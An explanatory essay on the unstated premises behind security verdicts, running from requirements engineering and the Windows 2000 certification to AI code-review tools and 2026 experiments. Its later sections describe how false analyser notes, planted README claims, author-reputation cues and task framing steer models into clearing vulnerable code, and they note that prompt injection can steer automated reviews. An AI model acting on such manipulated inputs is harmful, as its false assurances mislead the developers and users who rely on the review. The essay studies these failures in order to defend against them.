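# AI security reviews and the assumptions they leave unchecked

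## What a security verdict claims and what it takes for granted

In an AI security review, an AI model judges whether software is secure. The model may receive source code, the description of a protocol (the rules by which programs exchange messages) or a configuration (the settings under which a program runs). It returns a verdict that what it reviewed is secure or that it is not. Human experts have given such verdicts for decades and ran into the same basic difficulty, so the older literature on security engineering and product certification is a good place to start.

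The word "secure" is incomplete without a context, a bit like "far". *Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) describes an executive who uses a spreadsheet program on an office computer. The program itself has no security needs. Once the executive types in confidential figures, they need protection, and a lock on the office door might protect them as well as encryption would. Neither helps much if the walls are thin and the executive uses software that reads the figures aloud. The security needs change with the program's surroundings, even though the program stays the same.

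Security engineers describe those surroundings in a threat model, a statement of what is protected, from whom, and what the attacker can and cannot do. One line of a threat model might be "A stranger can send any request over the internet but has no password." Most systems also contain trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. A bank's login page sits on one. The scope of a review is whatever the reviewer examined. A premise, or assumption, is something that must be true for the verdict to hold, and premises very often concern things outside the scope. A certificate is a verdict issued for others to rely on, such as an approval to merge a change into shared code, an audit report, or a "verified" label. The people who rely on a certificate may never have seen its premises.

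### World, system and requirement

Requirements engineering, the study of how to work out what software has to achieve, offers the clearest way to write down how a security verdict depends on its assumptions. The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). In Zave's summary, requirements are only about the environment. A customer wants something to be true in the world, and software is a means to that.

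Three kinds of statement are involved, and University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of course notes, gives short definitions of each from the 1997 paper. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants. A domain assumption, W, describes the environment as it is "without or in spite of the machine". A specification, S, describes behaviour that programmers can build directly and that should help to bring R about. The job is complete when

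W, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that one can prove what stands on the right from what stands on the left. Both W and S are on the left. If a reviewer checks S with perfect care and W happens to be false, the argument gives no information about R. The system might still be safe, through luck or some other defence, but the review is no longer a reason to think so.

Haley and colleagues apply this form to security. Their premises are statements about how each part of a system behaves, including people and equipment, and their conclusion is the security requirement. Each premise may need its own argument, which has premises too, so at some point the analyst has to accept some claims about the world without further support. These claims are trust assumptions. According to Haley and colleagues, every analysis makes them, because nobody can examine every object that might matter. At the very least,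 the analyst assumes that whatever was left out will do no harm. Their example is the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, which most analysts would never think of including. Ken Thompson showed in his 1983 Turing Award lecture that a compiler can insert a hidden entrance into the programs it builds.

### A function that returns a file

Suppose a function takes a file's identifier, say 4182, and returns the file. The requirement R is that nobody receives a file they have no right to read. The specification S is that the function returns the file with the given identifier and nothing else on the disk. A competent reviewer can determine whether S holds by reading the function.

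But S is silent about who is asking, because the function never finds out. In this design a separate service stands in front of it and checks the requester first. W therefore has three parts:

- every request reaches the function through that service;
- the service correctly establishes who is asking;
- the service confirms that this person may read this particular file before it passes the identifier on.

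If all three hold, R follows from S. But if a colleague adds a second route to the function for a mobile app and leaves out the service, or if the service checks only for a valid login, a user can change 4182 to 4183 and read a stranger's file. This can happen even though the function hasn't changed and the reviewer's finding about S is still correct.

Practitioners know this flaw well as "broken object-level authorization" or "insecure direct object reference". *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* describes an attack in which attackers replace the identifier of their own resource with someone else's, and the system allows the call because it never checks permissions. Sequential identifiers make the problem worse because attackers can try them one by one.

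The obvious repair, adding a permission check to the function itself, is often right, but it removes fewer premises than one might expect. Haley and colleagues work through an example similar to the file one, a personnel database whose records only human resources (HR) staff may see. Their first attempt at a proof fails immediately because the system they have described has no way to identify its users. They list three solutions. The company could post a guard at the door so that every user is an HR employee, it could add a login, or the analyst could assume that all users work in HR, an assumption they call "dubious at best".

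The analysts choose the login, and the proof now works, but it depends on the new premise that anyone with valid HR credentials is a member of HR. This premise rests on three further trust assumptions and has exceptions, such as a dishonest HR employee. To deal with that exception, the analysts add a log of every use of HR credentials and an automatic e-mail to the HR director when someone uses them from outside the department. If they leave any exception unaddressed, they implicitly assume that it will never occur. The argument also depends on the trust assumption that the programmers implemented the system correctly, which is the one a code review can best test.

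So the login was an improvement. It replaced an assumption nobody should have believed with several that are easier to believe and check, which is probably the most a security measure can do.

### How much confidence survives the premises

Probability gives a rough measure of what unchecked premises cost. The chance that the requirement holds splits into two cases, one in which all the premises are true and one in which at least one is false:

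P(R) = P(R given W) × P(W) + P(R given not-W) × P(not-W)

The second term cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

P(R) ≥ P(R given W) × P(W)

Suppose a reviewer of the file function is 95% confident that R holds if the three premises do, and that each premise is independently 90% likely to be true. Then P(W) is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and the bound is 0.95 × 0.73, or about 69%. With these hypothetical figures, the reviewer can honestly report 95% confidence even though the review guarantees only about a 69% chance that R holds.

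The probability that the system is secure is at least 69%. With these numbers it could be as high as 96%, depending on what happens when a premise fails. If the identifiers are too long and random to guess, files may stay private even when the service fails to check, and the probability will be nearer 96%. If the identifiers are sequential, such as 4182, 4183, 4184, a missing check will almost always compromise security, and the probability will be close to 69%.

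The floor also depends, though modestly, on whether the premises are independent. If the three premises are always either all true or all false, because one careful or careless team is responsible for all of them, P(W) is 90% and the floor rises to about 86%. In the worst case, where no two premises ever fail at once, P(W) is 70% and the floor is about 67%. The number of premises has a larger effect. With ten independent premises at 90% each, the floor drops to 33%.

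The formula also helps a reviewer decide where to spend effort. If the reviewer studies the function until no doubt about it remains, the first factor rises from 95% to 100%, and the floor rises from 69% to 73%. If the reviewer instead confirms just one of the three premises, the floor rises to 77%. On these made-up numbers, confirming a premise by phoning whoever runs the service in front would raise the floor more than a perfect reading of the code.

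A security premise that holds in nine installations out of ten may still fail in nearly all the installations that are attacked, because attackers look for places where it is false. Haley and colleagues note that rigorous proofs of trust assumptions are hard to obtain, since the analyst has to allow for malice as well as accident.

### Premises in writing: Common Criteria and Windows 2000

Formal certification of security products deals with unstated assumptions by requiring people to write them down. Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories evaluate products such as operating systems and smart cards. Each evaluation starts from a security target, a document that identifies the product, the threats, the assumptions and the functions the product must provide. A security target may follow a protection profile, a reusable template for one type of product.

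Under Common Criteria (2022), evaluators take assumptions as true, and "they are not tested in any way". The sample assumptions include that users will not write down their passwords and that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. Assumptions may concern only the environment. A vendor cannot assume that the product's own access control works, because the laboratory's job is to find that out. An assumption can also be unacceptable if evaluators notice that it is unrealistic for the type of product.

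If a product contains third-party code that the laboratory has no evidence on, the code counts as part of the environment, and the vendor has to list "the component works as intended" among the things that the environment must supply. This turns the gap in the evaluation's scope into a written premise. A successful evaluation then concludes that if the product meets its requirements *and* the environment achieves its objectives, there is assurance that the stated threats are countered. This conclusion has nearly the same form as W, S ⊢ R.

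Windows 2000 is the best-known case of a gap between what a security verdict claims and how people understand it. In October 2002 it passed an evaluation at Evaluation Assurance Level 4, a grade for how much evidence and testing the evaluators require. It also conformed to the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), a template for such evaluations. NSA wrote the profile for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security, and stated that it was not meant for protection against determined, hostile and well-funded attackers.

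The *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) adopted all seven of the profile's assumptions. SAIC, a contractor, prepared it for Microsoft and also ran the evaluation.

| Label | What the evaluators took as true |
|---|---|
| A.LOCATE | The machines stand in controlled facilities that keep unauthorised people out |
| A.PROTECT | Nobody physically tampers with the security-critical hardware and software |
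| A.MANAGE | One or more competent people manage the system |
| A.NO_EVIL_ADM | Administrators are not careless, negligent or hostile, and they follow the instructions |
| A.COOP | Authorised users cooperate, in a benign environment |
| A.PEER | Every other system that Windows communicates with is under the same management and security policy |
| A.CONNECT | Connections to peripheral devices stay inside the controlled facilities, and internal paths to terminals have adequate protection |

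The A.PEER assumption alone excludes a lot, including ordinary uses of Windows 2000 such as running a web server that answers requests from the public internet. The evaluation also covered only three editions of the system, with Service Pack 3 and one particular hotfix, on eight listed models of Compaq and Dell hardware.

The evaluators went further than the profile required. NSA had asked only for level 3. The profile listed no explicit threats, and SAIC added nine, including a hostile program that imitates the login screen to collect passwords. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the US body that oversaw the evaluation, describes "a relatively benign environment" but warns that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to get around the controls. This is hard to reconcile with A.COOP, under which users are expected to cooperate. Even carefully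 written premises can leave a reader unsure what is being assumed about users. Moving from level 3 to level 4 increased confidence in S but not in W.

Microsoft's public announcement (2002) instead presented the award as the highest Common Criteria certification for the "broadest set of real world scenarios" that any operating system had achieved. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) was more careful, saying that the certificate made Windows 2000 a "securable" system, which is different from a secure one. In a mailing list message, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) objected to the profile itself. NSA had described it as suitable for a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro thought "moderate" was a very unfortunate word and a symptom of "grade inflation" in a community worried that customers might come to see real assurance as impossibly difficult.

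None of this makes the certificate false, because its conditions were published. Microsoft also repeated them in *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security*, a guide for the administrators who could meet some of them. But a buyer who read only the announcement would have had little idea that the conditions existed.

### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer who gets W wrong can give false assurance or raise a false alarm. False assurance is a statement that something is safe, or that a check exists, when that is untrue. For example, a reviewer might call the file function secure when the service in front of it never checks whether the user may open the file. A false alarm is a reported vulnerability that is not one under the system's actual threat model. A reviewer would raise a false alarm by reporting a missing permission check if the same function belonged to a program that runs on one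 person's laptop and opens only that person's files.

A developer discovers a false alarm by investigating it, which takes an hour and may leave them less patient with the next report. A false assurance goes unnoticed until an attacker finds the vulnerability. Reviewers who flag everything they cannot rule out will flag nearly every function in a large system, and developers will stop reading their reports. A reviewer who sees only the function has to guess at W, and no fixed rule for guessing avoids both errors. The reviewer can instead include the condition in the verdict ("secure if the caller has already checked permissions"), which is accurate but leaves someone else to check whether the condition holds.

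AI models now give security verdicts in several kinds of work. Developers ask them to comment on a proposed change before it joins the shared code, and in some teams to approve it. Security staff ask them to search whole codebases for vulnerabilities, or to decide which reports from other tools are real. Others ask them whether a protocol design or a cloud account's access rules are safe. A model reviewing a proposed change may receive only the altered lines and some of the surrounding files. The service that checks permissions may be in another team's repository, and the network rule that forces every request through that service may exist only as a setting in a cloud provider's control panel.

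## Where the premises of an AI review come from

An AI model can judge the file function without seeing the service in front of it, but to do so it needs premises about that service. These can come from documents people wrote, instructions built into the reviewing tool, the code the model is shown, or its own guesses about what is missing.

### Assumptions that people write down

Human analysts also rely on many assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2024), in *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling*, examined 640 assumptions from 96 threat models. The participants used STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They all analysed the same online service, which produces invoices and payslips and delivers them to recipients.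 One threat to this service is the same problem as with files 4182 and 4183, but with payslips.

The participants mostly used assumptions to rule out threats, with students doing so for 58% of their assumptions and experts for 74%. For example, an analyst who assumes that the encryption keys are safe can rule out every attack that begins with a stolen key. But students didn't state the role of about 70% of their assumptions, nor did experts for 58% of theirs. A typical assumption was "Passwords are encrypted," which doesn't show which threats to reconsider if it turns out to be false.

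Under a tenth of the assumptions mentioned the attacker, which is odd for a threat model. About 40% were claims that some security feature existed. Many of these would probably be invalid under Common Criteria, because they are about the product itself.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Ninety-one of the participants were master's students, most of whom had never heard of STRIDE before the course. The five experts contributed only 38 assumptions, so the gap between 58% and 74% is about six assumptions. Everyone worked on paper for two and a half hours on one application, and a deadline gives people a reason to rule threats out. But working analysts also have deadlines, and they probably use assumptions in a similar way.

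AI reviewing tools now read documents of this kind. *Claude Security*, Anthropic's manual for a plugin that scans whole repositories, asks users to keep two files up to date: the README, which introduces a project, and SECURITY.md, which usually holds its security policy. The scan takes into account what these files say about trusted users and intended behaviour. Users can also name up to ten files or type notes, and the manual warns that "a wrong statement can hide a vulnerability".

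Suppose the README for the file function states that the service in front of it checks every request. This was true until a colleague added the mobile app's route, and nobody has updated the README since. A model that relies on the README will classify the function's missing check as harmless. If people write assumptions mainly to exclude threats, as the students and experts did, errors in these documents will lead to false assurance more often than false alarms.

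Anthropic's *security guidance* describes the opposite choice for another plugin, which reviews code while the model is still writing it. Teams can set out their threat model in a file, but the file can only add checks. If a team writes a rule to ignore a class of vulnerability, the plugin still reports it. This prevents a mistaken rule from suppressing findings, but it also means a team cannot use the file to dismiss a recurring false alarm, even with good reason.

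The premises of an AI review sometimes come from the person whose work is under review. When the Claude Security plugin runs automatically on a proposed change, anyone who adds text to that change can steer the scan. Anthropic recommends this mode only for repositories where the owner trusts everyone who can submit code.

### Premises built into the tool

Some premises of an AI review come from the tool's instructions to the model, which are the same whatever code is under review. Most vendors keep these instructions private, but Anthropic has published those for one review command in Claude Code, its programming assistant. In *security review*, as it stood in July 2026, the model must act as a senior security engineer. It receives the lines that a developer has changed and can search the rest of the repository. It should report only new problems that it is more than 80% confident an attacker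 could exploit. Anthropic is open about the trade-off: "Better to miss some theoretical issues than flood the report with false positives."

The next part lists 18 kinds of finding to exclude and 12 "precedents" for judging the rest. Many of these are premises about things outside the changed lines.

| What the model has to accept | What must be true | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) and command-line options are trustworthy | Attackers cannot set them | A build server that runs strangers' code with settings the strangers chose |
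| Nobody can guess a UUID, a long identifier | The software generated it at random | Some kinds of UUID contain the time and the machine's network address |
| The server makes the permission checks that the code in a user's browser lacks | Someone wrote those checks | The server's code is in another team's repository |
| Someone else deals with outdated third-party libraries | The organisation has a process for this | A small team that has none |
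| Memory errors are impossible in the programming language Rust | The program contains no code marked "unsafe" | Programmers use this mark to get around some of the compiler's checks |

Most of these are sensible defaults. Attackers usually can't set a program's environment variables, and a model that flagged such attacks would raise a false alarm over nearly every program that reads a setting. But they are guesses about W that Anthropic made once for every repository, including ones where they are false. The rule on environment variables is also absolute. Any attack that depends on controlling one is "invalid", even though the same prompt earlier instructs the model to find out the project's own threat model.

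Two of the defaults, that random UUIDs can't be guessed and that writing web addresses to a log is safe, can fail together. Suppose the file function used random UUIDs instead of numbers like 4182, and nobody checked permissions. Anyone who had a file's web address could then open the file. A model that followed both defaults could approve the function and the logging, and every employee with access to the logs could read any file whose address was logged.

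The command has one copy of the model look for vulnerabilities. For each finding, another copy checks it against the exclusions and precedents and gives it a confidence score from 1 to 10. The command then drops findings that score below 8. The final report must contain the remaining vulnerabilities "and nothing else", and the required format has no place for assumptions. A developer who gets an empty report does not learn from it that denial of service was out of scope, or that the review treated environment variables as trusted. Those conditions are public, as they were for Windows 2000, but only in a separate document.

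Built-in premises are also copied from one reviewer to another. ty's *security-reviewer*, made for a different programming assistant, Continue, has the same wording about environment variables and UUIDs as Anthropic's reviewer, and even the same numbering mistake, with two exclusions numbered 16. Its users depend on Anthropic's guesses about their systems, perhaps without knowing it.

Anthropic also offers the review as an automatic check on GitHub, a site where programmers share and merge code. Anthropic's *claude code security review* states that the check is not hardened against prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in the material to steer the model. The check therefore assumes that its input is safe, and it should review only changes from trusted people. This excludes many of the changes an open-source project would most like to check.

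### Threat models that the tool drafts

OpenAI's security agent, Codex Security, starts from premises specific to the repository it reviews. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the agent first analyses the repository and drafts a threat model, which can cover what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The agent then uses this draft to look for vulnerabilities and rank them. Users can read and edit the draft, and OpenAI invites teams on the product's help page, *Codex Security*, to "update assumptions to match their environment".

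OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* lists what a good threat model contains, including entry points, trust boundaries and assumptions about authentication. Its example is an interface for changing customer accounts that relies on an internal service to establish who is making the request, much like the file function. OpenAI recommends editing the threat model first whenever the findings seem wrong, because it affects every later scan.

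This is better than a fixed list because the premises concern the actual system and the people who know the system can see them. The weak point is the first draft, where the agent tries to work out W from S, in Zave and Jackson's terms. The agent can learn from the code that a function relies on another service having checked the user, but not whether that service does so or whether every request passes through it. If the draft states this assumption as fact, it will look finished, and a busy team may never edit it.

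Users can also change the premises without opening the threat model. OpenAI says that when someone adjusts the severity of a finding, the agent can use that feedback to refine the threat model. If a developer marks a finding as minor because only staff can reach the page, later scans may treat similar findings as minor, even after the company opens the page to customers.

OpenAI reports that during the trial period the false positive rate fell by more than half and the share of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. Both improvements concern false alarms. OpenAI gives no figure for vulnerabilities the agent missed, which would be much harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in those repositories.

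OpenAI has also published *threat-model*, a set of instructions for a model that writes threat models as a separate step. The model must leave a user-supplied threat model unchanged unless the user asks for a revision. If a required document is missing, the model should ask for it and not make up a substitute. It may reuse a saved threat model only for the same version of the same repository. This last rule prevents reuse after the repository's code changes, but the mobile app's new route could be in another repository, in which case the saved threat model would still count as current.

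Anthropic's Claude Security plugin can also draft a threat model after asking the user about the system. For each vulnerability in an earlier report, it can then list whether the preconditions are met, not met or not shown in the material it read. The "not shown" category is valuable, and few reviews of any kind include it. However, the list covers only vulnerabilities that the scan reported, so if the scan reported nothing about the file function because it relied on the README, the list won't record that assumption.

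### A function without its callers

The choice of which code to show a model introduces premises, even when the model gets no documents or special instructions. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning. In 88% of them, the task was to look at a single function and decide whether it contained a vulnerability.

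To test whether this is possible even in principle, Risse and his colleagues drew 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three popular datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours comparing the functions with the patches that had fixed them. Only 151 of the 300 contained the vulnerability in question. In all 151 cases, a reader would have needed information from outside the function to know it was vulnerable.

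One example is a function in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, that divides an array into equal parts. The caller sets the number of parts, and the program crashes if that number is zero. This is a vulnerability if an attacker can get a zero to the function, but harmless if every caller checks the number first, and the function's code is the same in both cases. Across the datasets, 40% to 47% of the vulnerabilities depended on such values from callers, and 43% to 52% depended on the behaviour of other functions that the code calls.

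They then tried the reverse with 90 functions labelled "secure". For 82 of these, they could think of a reasonable surrounding program, though not necessarily an existing one, that would make the function vulnerable. They argued that "secure" is as incomplete a verdict on an isolated function as "vulnerable". This is a small example of W, S ⊢ R, with the callers as part of W.

When a missing check could go in either the caller or the function it calls, Risse and colleagues always attributed the flaw to the called function. The choice matters less than it may seem, because the danger of passing on an unchecked number depends on what the called function does with it.

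Models still score well on these datasets, possibly because they pick up on superficial patterns. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only how often each word occurred in a function. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerabilities found, was 86% on one dataset, compared with 96% for the best published method. On another it scored 62%, compared with 68%. It scored only 11% on the third, compared with 48%, but the first two results show that a high score on isolated functions is weak evidence that a model has inferred anything about the callers.

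The datasets consist mostly of C code, and many of the vulnerabilities are memory errors, which tend to depend on values from outside the function. The proportion of vulnerabilities with such dependencies might be lower in web applications. For example, a function that inserts text from a web request directly into a database query contains both the attacker's input and the dangerous operation, so a reviewer can often recognize the vulnerability from that function alone.

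Newer tools give the model more context. The plugin that Anthropic describes in *security guidance* runs a quick review after each step, starting from the changed lines. When the model commits its work, a slower review also reads the callers and related files. *Antaeus*, a research system for finding flaws in program logic, gives the model a security summary of the whole repository along with the code around each function. According to *Antaeus* (2026), a later stage compares each suspicious piece of code with similar code elsewhere in the repository and discards recurring problems, treating them as "project norms".

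That comparison should remove many false alarms, but it also assumes that whatever a project does everywhere is safe. It can expose a permission check missing from one function out of 20, but if the developers forgot the check in all 20, the omission looks normal. Anthropic's review command has a similar step, in which the model looks for departures from the project's established practices. The repository also doesn't contain everything that matters to security. Anthropic points out that the review reads source code and not "a running site or deployed service".

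### What models put in the gaps

Language models now write threat models for large organisations. Shostack's *Appsec roundup* (2026) links to an account of how the travel company TUI does this for more than 100 teams. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what happens when the description of a system is incomplete, though many test narrow tasks.

In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), models sorted six threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. They tended to label an attack that used a false network identifier as spoofing, when the correct category was elevation of privilege. They seem to have classified the attack by what the attacker sends and overlooked what the attacker gains. For an eavesdropping attack, nearly all the models chose information disclosure and left out the spoofing and tampering that could follow. This amounts to assuming that the attacker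 will do nothing more than listen. Current models are considerably stronger than those of early 2025 and may do better. Even so, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), which compared general models with ones trained further on security and telecommunications, found invented content, labels outside the permitted categories, and explanations that contradicted the labels.

Models can also be good at filling gaps, which creates a different problem because a plausible premise can still be false in the system under review. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) reports that leading models can propose a coherent set of defences from only a description of the threat and a list of available controls. To see what the models were inferring, the researchers asked four of them to reconstruct seven attack graphs, which are diagrams of the steps by which an attacker could advance through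 a system. The task had four versions, each with less context than the last. Since information was missing, the prompt reasonably asked for a "plausible" graph. Every version also gave the exact number of steps and connections in the correct graph, which a reviewer never has.

Some designers try to stop a model from inventing parts of a system. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that drafts attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into steps. The tool ties the model to evidence from the repository, rejects any threat involving a component that does not exist, and asks a human expert to mark false positives. These checks can catch an imaginary database, but they will not catch the omission of a real service that the repository never mentions, and the expert is not asked to add missing threats.

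*GARAGE* (2026) found a related limit in attack graphs for vehicles. Models did well with threats that follow general tactical patterns and poorly with ones that depend on how a particular vehicle works. It concludes that models can list candidate threats, but experts still have to judge whether an attack is feasible. The study describes this limit as independent of the model's capability. That seems right as long as the material given to the model lacks details about the vehicle, but a model that could obtain and test the vehicle's software might get much further.

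*threat modeling with llms*, a blog post, describes a small experiment that tried different ways of supplying the missing context for one sample application on Amazon's cloud. The model found 29% of the threats on a reference list when it had only model-generated context, and 43% when questions and answers were added. The full method found 86%. It also had a person check the model's assumptions and its descriptions of attackers, and it searched for attacks that pass through several components. The percentages fit a list of just seven threats, in which case the questions and answers helped the model find one more. Because the full method made several changes at once, the rest of the gain may come as much from the wider search as from the human checks.

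Such scores depend on a reference list, and whoever writes the list makes assumptions too. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed an experiment on whether advice from a language model helps people tell real threats from bogus ones. One of their bogus threats is that an outsider without an account or privileges submits code to a GitHub repository. They consider it bogus because owners can turn on branch protection, which restricts changes to the main lines of development. By that reasoning, the threat is bogus only if the owner has turned the setting on. A model that answered "real, unless branch protection is on" would be marked wrong even though it had identified the premise.

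*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes relying less on expert opinion and testing threat models against deliberately vulnerable applications. Because the flaws are known, a researcher can see which ones a threat model missed. This is a more reliable test of omissions than expert opinion, but a practice application has no real company around it, so it can't be used to check a threat model's assumptions about the services, settings and people that a real system depends on.

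## How models treat assurances they are given

An out-of-date README can spoil a review of the file function only if the model accepts it as accurate. Several experiments from 2026 measure how readily models accept such statements by keeping the code the same, changing what the model reads about it, and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Notes from a program analyser

Many review systems give a language model the output of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The output can include alarms, such as "nothing checks this index", and assurances, such as "line 12 checks this index". Both can be wrong, and in *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models detect such errors.

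Liu and Gao took their functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities. Each vulnerable function is paired with the same function after its developers fixed it, so a good reviewer should call the first vulnerable and the second safe. Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs, using eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. They wrote their own analyser to produce notes listing the checks that protect each risky operation and whatever the function leaves unprotected. They therefore knew which notes were true and could falsify some of them.

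| What the model reads along with the code | Functions in this condition |
|---|---|
| No notes | Vulnerable and fixed |
| All of the analyser's notes, which are true | Vulnerable and fixed |
| Only true notes about the operations that the fix affects | Vulnerable and fixed |
| Only true notes about other operations | Vulnerable and fixed |
| A false assurance that the missing check exists | Vulnerable |
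| A false alarm that an existing check is missing | Fixed |

Liu and Gao wrote notes containing false assurances that a model could refute by reading the function. One note cites line 12 as ensuring that an index is not negative, but line 12 contains only a return statement. They compared these notes with true ones about the same operations, so that only the truth of the notes varied.

The true notes hardly helped. Providing all of them raised the accuracy of two DeepSeek configurations by 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Providing only the notes on the relevant operations raised it by 4 to 6 points, which is also within the margin of error.

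False assurances made some models miss more vulnerabilities. With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions, but with false assurances it found 64%. It missed ten functions that it had caught before and caught one that it had missed. Liu and Gao later ran seven more models, and four of them had statistically significant drops in detection of 13, 14, 19 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the eleven configurations, and they sometimes raised it. With false alarms, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions, up from 67% with true notes.

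The models' written answers suggest how this happens. When a note raises an alarm, a model usually goes to the line in question, finds the check and reports that the note is mistaken. It more often repeats an assurance as fact and turns to something else. For example, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Alibaba's qwen-plus instead disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms. False assurances did not mislead it on these functions, but they lowered its score by 11 points on a later set.

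Believing a false assurance usually does more harm than believing a false alarm, so most of these models were sceptical of the wrong kind of note. Scepticism about alarms can also lead a model to dismiss real concerns. When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat check the notes as a separate task, it also rejected 45% of the true concerns.

### Measuring trust in two directions

Accuracy is a poor measure of how far a model trusts its notes. A model that flags nearly every function as vulnerable has little room to flag more after a false alarm, and it will go on catching most vulnerabilities whatever the assurances say. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

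a = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions

b = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on fixed functions

A = a − b

If a model follows both kinds of false note equally, the asymmetry A is zero. If it follows assurances more, A is positive.

Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations and may have fitted it to them. To guard against this, they wrote down their prediction and analysis before running seven more models. Across the seven, a averaged +0.11 and b averaged −0.06, for a mean asymmetry of +0.16 after rounding (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). The asymmetry was positive for six of the seven. The exception, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

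About a third of the asymmetry of 0.16 comes from the negative value of b, which means that false alarms made models *more* likely to clear a function. The asymmetry therefore does not mean that models missed 16 more vulnerabilities in every hundred.

Poor reading of the code doesn't seem to be the cause. In a pilot with deepseek-chat, Liu and Gao checked 337 of the model's statements about the structure of short Python programs, and all were correct. They then gave it 30 pairs of C and C++ functions. It judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the same notes came as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it tended to call the function safe once it had worked through the list.

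Thirty pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is worrying because many organisations run reviews from checklists. A checklist implies that nothing outside it matters. Haley and colleagues found much the same premise in every security analysis, and here a list of true statements was enough to introduce it.

### Telling a model to check

Liu and Gao tried several ways of telling the model not to trust the notes, but the gain from their best attempt did not replicate. They reworded every assurance as a claim to verify, and deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. Even after a correction for having tried four remedies, the probability of so large a gain by chance was about one in a thousand. When they repeated the test on 192 fresh pairs, detection rose from 38% to 45%, which is well within the range of chance.

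The best of the four remedies was chosen on the same functions used to measure it, so some of the original gain was probably luck. Anyone who has tuned a review prompt on a few dozen examples and never tested it on new ones may have made the same mistake.

Other changes to the prompt did less. Telling the model to quote the code before relying on a note gave a smaller gain that could have been chance. Printing the cited line next to each note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the false assurance. Deleting all the assurances did not improve detection in the vulnerable functions that had carried false ones. It also lowered detection by 10 points where the notes had been true, so true assurances had been helping the model somewhat.

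Checking the claims in a separate call to the model, before the review, worked better. In the first call, the model receives the function and the list of claims. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quotes the code its answer is based on. In the second call, the model reviews the function. It receives the confirmed and unclear claims, with the unclear ones marked, and a separate list of the refuted claims.

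Liu and Gao fixed this design in advance and ran it once on 300 new pairs. With false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy with true notes didn't change. It disputed a note in 114 of 141 answers, compared with 56 before. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but either change might be due to chance. The method therefore has good support for one model and weak support for the other, and it needs twice as many calls.

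In development, hiding the refuted claims raised detection by 6 points, while listing them as refuted raised it by 13, so the reviewing model apparently needs to see the contradiction. Having the model reach a verdict before it saw any notes gave little protection against false assurances, but it was the only arrangement that made true notes measurably useful.

For the file function, the claim "the service in front checks every request" would come back as unclear, because nothing in the function can settle it. The reviewer would then see the claim marked as unconfirmed by the code. That is better than treating it as a fact, but somebody would still have to find out whether it is true. Liu and Gao also tested only false claims that the function itself can refute.

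### The author, the earlier verdict and the question

A review tool also gives the model information that it can't check by reading the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds: who wrote the code, what an earlier analysis concluded, and how the prompt describes the task. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on C/C++, Java and Python code. Each kind of information had a reassuring and an alarming version, each in two wordings.

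| What changed | Reassuring versions | Alarming versions | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of the task | Clearing safe code keeps development moving; check that the code follows guidelines | Missing a flaw can lead to a breach; look for violations of the guidelines | 33.2% |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe; the code passed its checks | The analysis marked it vulnerable; the code did not pass | 23.5% |
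| Author's reputation | A principal security engineer; a long-time contributor | A newly hired junior developer; a first-time contributor | 18.4% |

These percentages are relative. Shahriar and colleagues took the gap between the shares of vulnerabilities a model found under the two versions and divided it by the share it found under a neutral prompt. If a model finds 60% of vulnerabilities with the neutral prompt, 65% with the alarming version and 45% with the reassuring one, the gap is 20 points and the shift is 20/60, or 33%.

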